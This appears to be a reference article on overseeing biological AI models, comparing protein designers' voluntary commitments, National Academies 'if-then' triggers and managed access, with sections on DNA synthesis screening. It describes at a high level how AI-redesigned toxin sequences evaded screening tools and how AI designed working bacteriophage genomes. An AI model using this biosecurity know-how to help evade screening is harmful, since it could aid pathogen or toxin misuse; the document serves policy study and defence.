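# Proposals for Overseeing Biological AI Models at Each Stage of Development

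## Biological AI models and the stages at which they can be overseen

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to produce predictions, insights or designs in biology. Scientists use these models in basic research and to develop vaccines, medicines, enzymes and materials. Some models could also help a malicious user engineer a dangerous pathogen. Governments already have procedures for reviewing risky laboratory experiments, but these are poorly suited to software. Since 2024, three groups have proposed alternatives.

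Scientists who design proteins published the earliest proposal, a 2024 statement that grew out of an October 2023 summit on AI safety. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries joined it, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. It is a voluntary promise with no enforcement, and the scientists' signatures do not imply that their institutions endorse it.

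An expert committee of the National Academies wrote *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) for its US government sponsors after a 2023 executive order on AI called for a study. The committee's recommendations are not legally binding.

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. The paper is addressed to funders, model developers and the platforms that host models. They describe their guidance as non-prescriptive, and nobody is legally required to follow it.

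The protein designers rely on personal commitments. The National Academies' committee relies on triggers for an assessment, and NTI relies on tiered access for verified users.

### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. In 2021, AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold solved the 50-year-old challenge of computationally predicting that shape from the amino acid sequence, according to the National Academies. AlphaFold 3, a later version from Google DeepMind, predicts a structure from a sequence the user enters.

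Design works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts with a task, such as binding to a virus and blocking it, and the model proposes amino-acid sequences for proteins that might do it, including some not found in nature. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can generate such sequences. According to UW Medicine, the products of protein design so far include medicines, vaccines, specialised enzymes and biomaterials, and AI has increased the number of laboratories able to do the work. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for structure prediction.

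A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude learns from a much broader range of data than a biological model and answers questions on almost anything. The National Academies' committee left chatbots out of its study but included scientific language models trained or fine-tuned on biological data (fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of data). The distinction therefore depends on the training data, regardless of how the model was built. However, the committee did consider future uses of chatbots as interfaces or assistants for biological models, which would presumably reduce the skill needed to run them.

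The same model output can be used to protect people or to harm them. Carter and Butchello give the example of a model that offers insight into an emerging virus, such as how deadly it is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers need that information, but it could also help someone design a more harmful variant. They add that many biological models do not contribute significantly to such risks, which is a good reason not to treat them all alike. It is less clear how much the riskier models can do. The National Academies' committee described continuing uncertainty about how well models design new biological functions, and noted that concern about engineered pathogens predates AI.

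### Code, training data, weights and API

Whether anyone can oversee a model depends a great deal on which parts of it people outside the developer have. Many developers call a model fully "open source" only if its code, training data and weights are all public. Carter and Butchello explain what each of these gives the person who has it.

The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. A reviewer can use the code alone to judge what the developer has contributed to the field, which may be all a journal needs, but cannot run the trained model without more than the code. The training data are the examples from which the model learns. Someone with the code, the data, technical skill and enough computing power can train a model that performs equally well. Publishing the code and data but withholding the trained model therefore restricts access only while training costs too much for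 most people, and the restriction will weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the data are not public, the developer can control access to the model by controlling access to the data.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and together with the code they make up the full trained model. Anyone with the weights, the code and a suitable computer can run the model, fine-tune it for another purpose and pass it on without oversight. They can also remove any safeguard the developer built in, such as a watermark or a screening system. Once all the components are public, some version will probably stay public for good, even if the developer later withdraws them.

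An API (application programming interface) avoids most of this. The model stays on the host's computers, and users send requests and receive answers. The host can monitor requests, keep the safeguards in place and shut out users who break the rules. A few of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed also said that combining an API with basic checks on users makes it less likely that chatbots or other automated programs will reach the model.

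Developers already mix these forms of release. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API, but gives the weights only to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. Companies restrict access partly to protect their models as commercial property, but Carter and Butchello report that security and the potential for misuse often influence these decisions too.

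### How governments review experiments

Biologists have long called the underlying problem "dual use" because the same research can be used to improve human welfare or to make a weapon. The usual way of reviewing such research goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council. The committee found that no national or international body was then responsible for assessing an experiment's potential for misuse before the experiment began.

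The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs, make a pathogen more virulent (or a harmless microbe virulent), make a pathogen more transmissible, change the range of hosts it infects, help it evade diagnosis or detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. A researcher planning one would declare it on the form that already went to the local biosafety panel, which reviewed genetic engineering at each institution. The panel would weigh the benefits against the dangers and refer hard cases to a national advisory board. The committee argued that review had to come this early because results spread through personal contacts and conference talks well before publication. It recommended that scientists and journals govern publication themselves.

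Twenty years later, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) applied the same logic to federally funded research. A project fell into the first of its two categories if it met three conditions: it involved an agent or toxin from a specified set, experts could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, and somebody could misapply the results, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if its likelihood was non-trivial, even if experts were far from confident it would occur. The nine outcomes closely resembled the seven from 2004. The second, stricter category covered pathogens with pandemic potential. In both categories, the lead scientist made the first assessment, a review panel at the institution checked it, and the federal government had to approve a plan to reduce the risks before the work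 could proceed.

That policy is no longer in force. Its effective date was 6 May 2025, but an executive order that month began the process of replacing it, and the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it on 20 July 2026. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes in a biological agent and could have significant negative consequences for society. An independent body must review work that could lead to such an outcome before an agency can fund it. The new policy has no fixed list of agents, so the judgement now depends on risk, whatever the organism.

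The outcomes have changed little in 22 years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson observes that most of the seven outcomes appeared in the 2004 report. The clearest addition is research that makes a host population more susceptible to an agent, which the 2024 policy already included.

Much of the detail is still to come. According to *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), federal agencies have 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to publish guidance. Projects covered by the notice's earlier warnings about dangerous gain-of-function research stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

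The U.S. Government's 2024 and 2026 policies differ less on purely computational work than their titles suggest. The 2024 policy did not require oversight of such work, but encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, whoever paid for it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. The 2026 policy does not prohibit computational research, even to design novel forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern" (research in a listed country, or by a listed institution or person abroad). The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a covered agent that came out of computational research. It no longer encourages voluntary oversight; instead, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet.

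### Why a model is hard to fit

Suppose a university team applies for a federal grant to train a model that predicts how readily variants of a respiratory virus would spread. The 2024 conditions would not cover the project, because the team handles only data, not a biological agent, and produces model weights rather than an experimental outcome. The project could also go ahead under the 2026 policy. If a second, federally funded team then used the model's predictions to plan the construction of a variant, it would have to submit that plan for review. A private company with no federal funds would only be strongly encouraged to set up an equivalent process, and a person who meant harm would not seek review at all.

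The procedure fits AI models poorly because it assumes a single experiment, with materials, a plan and a result that experts can estimate beforehand. A model's results depend on what its users ask, and a user may be a stranger to the developer, working years later on a problem the developer never considered. The lead scientist on the original grant cannot honestly attest to what all those users will do. Fine-tuning makes this worse, since a later user can add abilities that the model lacked when it was last examined.

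The other difficulty is that models are easy to copy. US law requires laboratories to register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens, so officials know where the legitimate stocks are. A similar register could not keep track of model files, which anyone can duplicate in minutes. The same is true of scientific papers, and the 2004 committee accepted this when it left publication to the judgement of scientists and journals. But a reader needs training to use a paper, whereas a model does part of the expert's work for whoever runs it. How much of that work it does varies by model and has to be determined empirically.

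The American choice to wait for a physical plan has some merit, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone. The National Academies' committee also pointed out that basic research adds to knowledge in small increments, which makes it very hard to decide in advance which information to protect. Delaying every computational project on pathogens would also delay much vaccine research. However, waiting allows oversight only of people who submit to review, and by the time one of them proposes to build something, an openly released model can no longer be recalled.

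### Six stages

Someone could also step in at several points between the first grant application and a finished biological product. The table divides these points into six stages. The stages are this reference's own way of comparing the three proposals, none of which uses exactly this list.

| Stage | What happens | Who could apply a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and funding | A team decides what to build and looks for money | The team, its institution, the funder |
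| Data collection | Scientists generate or gather the biological data | Laboratories, database owners, funders |
| Training and evaluation | The developer trains the model and tests what it can do | The developer, outside testers |
| Release | The developer publishes code, data or weights, or opens an API | The developer, journals, hosting platforms |
| Use | People put questions to the model | The host of the API; almost nobody if the weights are public |
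| Physical production | A laboratory or company makes the DNA, protein or organism | Makers of synthetic DNA, biosafety committees, funders |

Existing US review applies at the first and last stages in the table, because it works through funding and is triggered by a plan for physical production. A model differs most from an experiment at the four stages in between.

These stages do not always happen in order. Someone who downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them on new data returns to data collection and training, outside the original developer's control. Decisions at one stage also affect oversight at later ones. A developer who offers a model only through an API keeps some control over its use, but publishing the weights gives up that control and leaves physical production as the next point at which an outsider can intervene. Early oversight is difficult because a funder at the planning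 stage has to judge a model that does not yet exist, based on the proposal and what similar models have been able to do.

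## Voluntary commitments by protein designers

On 25 October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit in Seattle on the responsible use of AI in protein design. Leading academics attended, along with funders, companies, officials from the White House science office and specialists in cybersecurity and DNA synthesis, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023). Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the organisers explicitly modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA.

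After the summit, the institute planned to help write voluntary guidelines. It hoped they would set standards for the community and encourage individual scientists to behave ethically, for example by obliging them to report concerning research practices. It was also talking to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of DNA makers, about stronger screening of orders. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), the statement that came out of these discussions, includes both ideas. It was launched on 8 March 2024 at a conference in Boston.

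Researchers who actively develop AI for predicting or designing biological molecules can sign the statement, and anyone can join a separate list of supporters. Published counts sometimes mix the two. A week after the launch, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), published by Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, reported 154 signatures from 28 countries. It named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the signers, but he was on the supporters' list. By April 2025 there were 186 signatories. Most are academics, but some have affiliations with companies such as Merck, Microsoft and Ginkgo Bioworks.

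The signers all signed as individuals, so their signatures do not bind the companies where some of them work. GeekWire noted that nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signers, but the April 2025 list includes two people from the company.

### The ten commitments

Each commitment comes with a list of suggested ways to carry it out, and the statement lets each signatory act in whatever way is "appropriate for them". The table assigns the commitments to the six stages of a model's development.

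| Commitment | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Planning and funding |
| 2. Support the response to disease outbreaks and other emergencies | None in particular (it encourages a beneficial use) |
| 3. Buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders to the industry standard | Physical production |
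| 4. Support better methods of screening | Physical production |
| 5. Keep evaluating one's own software, and seek to identify and mitigate meaningful risks | Training and evaluation; release |
| 6. Support better methods of evaluation | Training and evaluation |
| 7. Review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | All |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | All, including use |
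| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of one's research | Release |
| 10. Revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | All |

No commitment deals specifically with data collection. Under the statement, experts should consider whether publishing a training dataset would add to the risk, but scientists don't have to refrain from gathering any kind of data. The statement also does little at the use stage. A signatory who learns that someone intends to use protein design for harm should report it, but a developer who has published a model's weights will rarely know who is using them.

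Commitment 3 is the most concrete, because a laboratory's invoices would show whether it buys its DNA from a company that screens. The people making this promise are presumably not the ones anyone is worried about, so its main value is probably the commercial pressure it puts on suppliers. Scientists who lead laboratories buy a lot of DNA, and a supplier that refuses to screen would lose their business. The statement suggests that scientists should share a list of suppliers that screen, and that screening should become a condition for publishing a paper.

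### Evaluation before release

Commitment 5 comes closest to a rule about which models a developer may publish. Signatories promise to "continuously evaluate" their own protein design software and to "seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks". Firmer steps appear only among the suggestions: evaluate a system before release, resolve any meaningful risks, and limit the release if some of them cannot be resolved. Read strictly, the commitment does not require signatories to withhold anything.

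As a general rule, the statement says that decisions about release should start from "the guiding principle of scientific openness", and that developers should limit access to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". Openness is therefore the default, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict a model. The statement also warns against overstating risks or using them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science.

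The effect then depends on how a developer interprets "identified" and "meaningful". A risk can be identified only if somebody looks for it, so a developer who evaluates a model cursorily will have fewer grounds for restricting it than one who evaluates it thoroughly. The statement does not define "meaningful", but it does say that an assessment should cover the risks a release would add "in the context of existing risks and risk mitigation strategies", which implies a comparison with what people can already do. This comparison is sensible for a single model, but in a series of models, each might add only a little risk to the one before and pass the test, even if the last was far more dangerous than the first.

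The term "unresolved" is just as vague. A developer might claim to have resolved a risk by removing some of the training data, by filtering the model's output, or by pointing out that companies that make DNA already screen orders. The statement calls for assessments to be based on evaluations by scientists who know the field. It does not require those scientists to be independent of the developer, and it names nobody to settle disagreements, so in practice the developer decides whether a risk is resolved.

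*Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) discusses dual-use abilities such as predicting how strongly viral proteins bind to a receptor on human cells. One laboratory might judge the risk of a model with this ability meaningful and offer it only through an API. Another might decide that existing tools are nearly as good and publish the weights of a very similar model. Both would have complied with the statement, but publishing the second model's weights would largely cancel the effect of restricting access to the first.

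### What evaluation looks like so far

In response to questions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Curtis and colleagues, four researchers associated with Rosetta Commons, said they knew of no common method for evaluating the risks of biological models. They also knew of no developer that had decided in advance what result would require it to act. A developer who wants to honour commitment 5 therefore has to devise its own test and decide what result would require action.

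The evaluations they did find varied widely. Before releasing AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind interviewed outside experts in fields from DNA synthesis to national security. EvolutionaryScale compared versions of its protein models on several tasks, including one involving viruses. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison calculated what share of the viruses in its training data infect humans and other mammals. All apparently began after the developer had already paid for the main training run. None included laboratory tests, which would be expensive and potentially dangerous.

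There are technical reasons for this variety. Developers can test a chatbot partly by checking whether it refuses harmful requests, because the wording of a request may show what the user wants. No one can infer a user's intentions from a string of amino acids, and a model that refused to predict some structures would be failing at its scientific task. Biological models also differ so much in their inputs and outputs that no single test would suit them all. The computing power used to train a model is a poor substitute for a test. Curtis and colleagues point out that one of the most effective models for predicting the effects of changes in viral proteins can be trained on an ordinary laptop in minutes.

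Their recommendations define "meaningful" more fully. They would consider whether a model can reliably confer characteristics that seriously threaten public health or the environment, regardless of the pathogen. They would also consider whether older methods can achieve the same thing with similar effort, who could plausibly attempt an attack, and how hard it is to turn a design into a weapon. Only the models most likely to confer such characteristics would need evaluation. They also suggest advisory bodies that could help researchers assess a model while they are still planning it, earlier than commitment 5 requires.

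Curtis and colleagues also object to restricting access on practical grounds. Many biological models come from small academic groups that may not be able to vet users or run a server indefinitely, so a duty to control access could leave a model unavailable to everyone. Other researchers often need to see inside a model to check its results or build on it, which an API does not allow. Curtis and colleagues argue that if access controls are warranted for an academic model, someone else should help pay for them.

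### What researchers think about restrictions

The reply to NIST included a short survey of about 50 people. Roughly three quarters answered at a Rosetta Commons conference in Copenhagen in November 2024, where the organisers showed a link on a screen. The rest answered through the consortium's online workspace.

About half of those asked had seen at least one published article or preprint whose safety or security implications concerned them. They disagreed widely on whether such concerns ever justify limiting access to protein design tools. Most doubted the credibility of the justifications developers had given for doing so.

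Google DeepMind's handling of two models illustrates that distrust. The company withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations in human proteins, and cited potentially unsafe uses. Some researchers suspected that it had other reasons too. *Nature* then published AlphaFold 3 without its code, and after scientists protested in an open letter, a Google DeepMind employee announced that the weights would follow within six months. Some wondered how serious the original reason for withholding them had been. These cases make the statement's warning about unjustified excuses easier to understand, since a security argument can also protect a commercial interest.

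Most respondents also felt able to evaluate the safety and security implications of their own research. When asked in an open question how they had done so, some described checking individual proteins, for example for toxicity, but none described assessing a model. Their confidence is therefore only limited support for self-assessment. The survey also provides little evidence about developers. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents may mainly have been users of the tools, and most were from Europe.

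### DNA synthesis as a checkpoint

The signatories are willing to make openness the default partly because they expect a later safeguard to catch dangerous designs. Their argument has three premises, of which the statement spells out only the first:

1. A protein designed on a computer can't harm anyone until somebody physically makes it.
2. Making it requires synthetic DNA that encodes it.
3. The companies that make synthetic DNA can recognise a dangerous order and stop it.

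The statement concludes that DNA synthesis is "a key biosecurity checkpoint" for the field. Synthesis is a good place for checks because companies that make DNA are far easier to find than copies of a model, and they see both what a customer wants and who the customer is. A check there also works the same way whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or no model. The think tank IFP calls synthetic DNA the most promising point of intervention at present, although it counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on the problem full-time.

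The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is mostly true, but it does not mean the buyer has to use a company that screens. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), screening is voluntary, and some firms already sell benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce a design itself. For those machines, the safeguard has to be a check on who buys them. DailyAI reported that LeCun drew the same conclusion when he signed up as a supporter, and wanted governments to regulate the synthesis machines and their firmware and leave AI research alone.

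The third premise depends on how screening works. A company that sells synthetic nucleic acids compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and reviews any that resemble an entry too closely, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 review. It also checks the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose. The comparison can miss dangerous proteins that no longer look much like the natural ones, and protein design models can produce such proteins.

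### Testing the screening software

Two of the statement's signatories, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, came across this weakness while preparing for the 2023 summit. They alerted the industry consortium and biosecurity experts in the US government, and spent months working on a fix with the makers of screening software before publishing anything. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues then described the problem and the fix in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025).

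The team started with 72 natural proteins of concern, mostly toxins plus a few viral proteins. It used three openly available design models to generate 76,080 sequences for altered versions of these proteins. It used another AI model to estimate which versions would keep the original shape and might therefore still work. Four developers of screening software then ran the sequences through their tools.

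The tools recognised nearly all of the proteins in their natural form but were unreliable on the altered versions. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story in *Science*. The developers then updated their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the same project by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, puts the average detection rate after the updates at 97%, counting only the altered versions that computer measures rated as more likely to keep working. The team published its general findings but restricted access to the sensitive data.

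The study does not show that anyone could have made a working toxin this way, because the team produced none of the proteins and nobody knows how many would function. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that the study had not addressed whether the proteins could be produced in practice, and that getting from a sequence to a useful amount of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Laboratory tests would settle some of this, but the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told NPR, in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit such tests.

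It is also unclear how many people are attempting misuse. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and chairs the board of the industry consortium, said in the same report that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He took this as a sign that the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. The figure is reassuring, but it excludes any attempts that nobody noticed.

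So the third premise holds for now, provided that the companies keep their software up to date. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) concluded that the updated tools work against today's widely used design models but that sufficiently better models would defeat them. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn, and proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case. As of July 2026, nobody had such a tool ready for use on real orders.

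This matters for the openness rule because a developer may count screening among the "existing" safeguards when judging whether a risk is meaningful, and that judgement then depends on how well the screening works. The companies can update their software once someone finds a weakness, but the developer can't recall published weights. A model that looked safe to publish in 2024 might not look safe after a discovery like Microsoft's.

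On the other hand, openness helped fix the weakness in screening. The Microsoft team used open design models to find it, and Curtis and colleagues argue more generally that open tools let screening advance alongside design. On this evidence, screening is probably enough to justify publishing most protein design models, but probably not enough by itself to justify publishing the most capable ones.

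### Screening rules in the United States and Europe

The signatories promise to buy from companies that screen orders, but only governments can require every company to screen, and they have started to move toward that. In 2024 the White House science office issued a screening framework, which recommended that companies meet a stricter technical standard by October 2026. By April 2026 the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU had put forward guidance or legislation on the systematic screening of orders, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

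A US Senate bill, S.3741, could turn voluntary practice into law. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) predicts that the bill will advance through the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026 and 2027 and that screening by similarity will become a federal requirement, though a forecast is only weak evidence. It warns that such a law would make companies use a method that protein design models are gradually weakening. That is a good reason to write the law in terms of what screening has to catch, but a poor reason to delay it. A universal requirement would at least reach companies that do not screen at all, which better software cannot do.

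Protein designers themselves seem to favor screening and tracking DNA orders. Curtis and colleagues suggest that getting every country to adopt screening and setting up systems to track orders may be more urgent than developing the next generation of tools. Hunter (2024), in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, reports that David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design, and the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed in January 2024 that companies store the sequences they make. The institute now advocates universal screening and logging of all synthetic DNA in its *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. A log could help investigators trace an order that had slipped through screening, though it would not stop the order.

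### The case for and against self-governance

The statement can be criticised for obliging its signatories to do little. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the commitments contained many general principles but relatively few concrete actions, although it welcomed the promise to revise them. It added that the pledge might reassure the public and "forestall onerous regulations", which a sceptic could see as a motive for signing. The organisers did not claim that the text was enough. When GeekWire asked whether it would have any impact, Haydon replied that implementation was "the next and most important step".

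The signatories have a reasonable case for starting with their own community. They understand the models better than most officials do, and the right precautions differ between fields. Haydon argued that what works for large language models will not necessarily work in chemistry or molecular biology. The field is also international, and researchers in 28 countries could agree on norms long before their governments agreed on a law. Norms have some force in a community where people review each other's papers and train each other's students, and in commitment 10 the signatories agree to pass them on.

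Clara Schoeder of Leipzig University, a signatory, told heise online after the *Science* study that lengthy authorisation procedures could hold up legitimate research, such as developing vaccines based on viral sequences. Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University, another signatory, complained that the study made it look as though scientists had not yet dealt with the problem, when they had been working on it for two or three years. Dirk Lanzerath, of the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences, opposed relying on goodwill and called for binding policies.

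Both sides have a point, because self-governance works much better for some of the commitments than for others. Fixing the screening software took scientists who understood protein design, companies willing to share their tools and enough trust to keep the weakness secret for months. A regulator would have struggled to order any of that. Self-governance is less suited to deciding whether to publish a model, because the person judging the risk has often spent years on the model and will gain citations from releasing it, and the signatories' own rule is to lean towards release.

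Later work by the same community has focused on the cooperative tasks. In January 2025, Rosetta Commons and its partners, including the vaccine funder CEPI, held a workshop in Washington, DC, for scientists and policy specialists. It opened with a presentation of the statement and included a session on how to implement it, according to Rosetta Commons' *Bridging Science and Policy* (2025). *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published that June, lists the recommended actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders.

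The actions focus on making DNA screening work for AI-designed sequences, assessing the risks and benefits of what design tools can do, and creating regular forums for scientists and policy specialists to meet. These correspond closely to commitments 4, 6 and 7. Developers could eventually use better capability assessments to determine which risks count as meaningful, but somebody would still have to decide what result should stop a release.

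## Triggers set by new data and new capabilities

The protein designers left each developer to decide when a model is risky enough to need attention, but the National Academies committee gave that job to the US government. Its March 2025 report describes what biological AI models could do at the time and proposes a way for officials to notice when that description goes out of date.

The US Department of Defense sponsored the study, according to the news release *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). Lynda Stuart and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, co-chaired the committee. Stuart is a former executive director of the Institute for Protein Design, which had organised the protein designers' summit. At a briefing in June 2024, officials from the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office asked for a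 balanced account of benefits and risks. According to the National Academies, the committee saw no classified information and did not attempt a threat assessment. It examined what the models can do and did not consider who might want to misuse them.

### Capability uplift

The National Academies committee wanted to know a model's capability uplift (∆AI), the difference between what someone can do with a biological AI model and what the same person could do without it. Some alarming abilities add little by this measure. The committee noted that researchers already have several methods that don't use AI for predicting single traits of a pathogen, such as how fast it spreads. A model that makes the same predictions slightly better has a small uplift, however sensitive the information is.

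Biologists who engineer organisms work in a cycle: they design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. The committee found that biological models gave the largest uplift in the design step, where they can reduce a long list of candidates to a number that a laboratory can handle. The laboratory still has to build and test those candidates, and the committee did not think that the models made that work much easier.

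Uplift is only one part of risk. For the rest, the committee used four factors from *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a National Academies report of 2018:

- **Usability of the technology:** how readily someone could put it to work.
- **Usability as a weapon:** what production and delivery would involve, how many casualties to expect and how predictable the results would be.
- **Requirements of actors:** the expertise and resources an attacker would need.
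- **Potential for mitigation:** how well others could prevent an attack or limit the harm.

The factors help an analyst see when a technical advance changes only one part of the problem. For example, a model might make a weapon much easier to design without making it any easier to produce or deliver.

### The findings of March 2025 and what has changed

The committee looked at three harmful applications, from the simplest biology to the most complex.

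**Toxins and other biomolecules.** Models could already design new toxins and redesign known ones. The committee expected any resulting harm to stay local, well short of an epidemic. Wittmann and colleagues' October 2025 screening study does not change this finding, because the team redesigned toxins with AI but did not produce any of them.

**Modification of existing pathogens.** Models might capture very specific features linked to virulence (how severe a disease the pathogen causes), but they could not do much more, because the data were patchy and often contained errors, and because virulence depends on many interactions between a pathogen and its host. The National Academies committee suggested that the evolution of viruses might remain unpredictable even with the best AI and the fastest computers. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a University of Virginia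 commentary from February 2026, repeated the committee's finding as a description of current models. It summarises the committee's report and adds no new tests, so it is weak evidence that nothing had changed since the report.

The National Academies committee found that no available model could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train a model to do so. It considered this capability the most serious potential uplift because it could lead to a pandemic-scale threat.

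The finding about new viruses has gone out of date fastest. In September 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute released a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which described using AI models trained on DNA sequences to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked. One of the researchers told Science News in *AI generated its first working genome* that this was the first time AI had generated an entire genome. The peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in August 2026.

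In the same issue, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote that AI can now compose viral genomes but that "the governance to safely steer it" does not exist, as quoted by Common Dreams. The committee's broader conclusion still stands, though, because it concerned transmissible agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the bacteriophage study does not show that AI can design such an agent. But the impression that AI was far from designing any working virus no longer holds.

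### The if-then strategy

The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so Recommendation 2 asked the Department of Defense and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to develop an "if-then" strategy. The two agencies would continuously evaluate which biological data are available, how good the data are and what models can do with them. If someone collects a certain dataset, officials should look for a certain capability, and if that capability appears, they should watch for a certain output.

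The National Academies committee gave four examples, two about datasets and two about models:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Clear links between viral sequences and measures of virulence become known | Evaluate whether AI models can predict or design virulence or the ability to cause disease |
| Robust sets of related viral sequences, linked to data on how disease spreads, become available | Assess whether new models of transmissibility are emerging that someone could use to design threats |
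| Models can infer from a pathogen's sequence how it causes disease and spreads | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more virulent or transmissible |
| Models could predictably generate a novel virus that is able to replicate | Assess the risk of bioweapon development |

The dataset examples apply during data collection, and the model examples apply during training and evaluation. The third response depends on how people use a model afterwards, which is hard to observe once the weights are public.

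The committee also wanted the strategy to include benchmarks and metrics for tracking data and capabilities, and thresholds that would trigger a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk when a capability passed them. Each assessment would use realistic threat models covering all four factors from 2018, and the agencies could test AI models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The committee suggested no figures for the thresholds, so until the agencies set some, much depends on how they interpret "clear", "robust" and "predictably".

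### How a trigger differs from a stage gate

A stage gate is a check that every project must pass at a set point. The 2024 US policy on dual-use research used stage gates for the federally funded projects it covered. A trigger requires action only after a particular change occurs, such as the publication of a dataset.

Triggers burden researchers less than gates do. A gate puts many harmless projects through review to catch a few dangerous ones, and many biological models add little to the risk. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), also from the University of Virginia, favours triggers because officials would respond to observable indicators rather than restrict research based on speculation about future misuse.

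Triggers still require speculation, because whoever writes the list of conditions has to choose which datasets to watch, and that choice amounts to a prediction about how a dangerous capability will arise. A gatekeeper can also count on hearing about a project because the team has to submit it, whereas officials who rely on triggers have to look for new developments themselves and may never find out if they miss one.

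The consequences also differ. A reviewer at a gate can refuse permission, whereas the four responses in the committee's examples are all forms of evaluation or monitoring, which an agency could carry out without limiting access to any model. Recommendation 2 does not specify the steps to reduce risk.

The two approaches can work together. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), Inglesby and Hanke responded to the bacteriophage study by calling for legally required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. This would provide a check at the physical production stage even if no official had noticed a new capability. The committee also regarded screening as an important, though imperfect, checkpoint.

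### Why new data might give early warning

The committee argues for monitoring data because a biological model cannot do much until someone has gathered suitable examples for it to learn from. Suitable data on dangerous viruses are scarce and slow to produce, so officials who saw the data accumulating would have time to prepare before a model could use them.

AlphaFold is the main precedent. Its developers trained it on a public database of protein structures, most of which individual laboratories had worked out over several decades. Anyone following the database could have seen that the data for a prediction model was accumulating.

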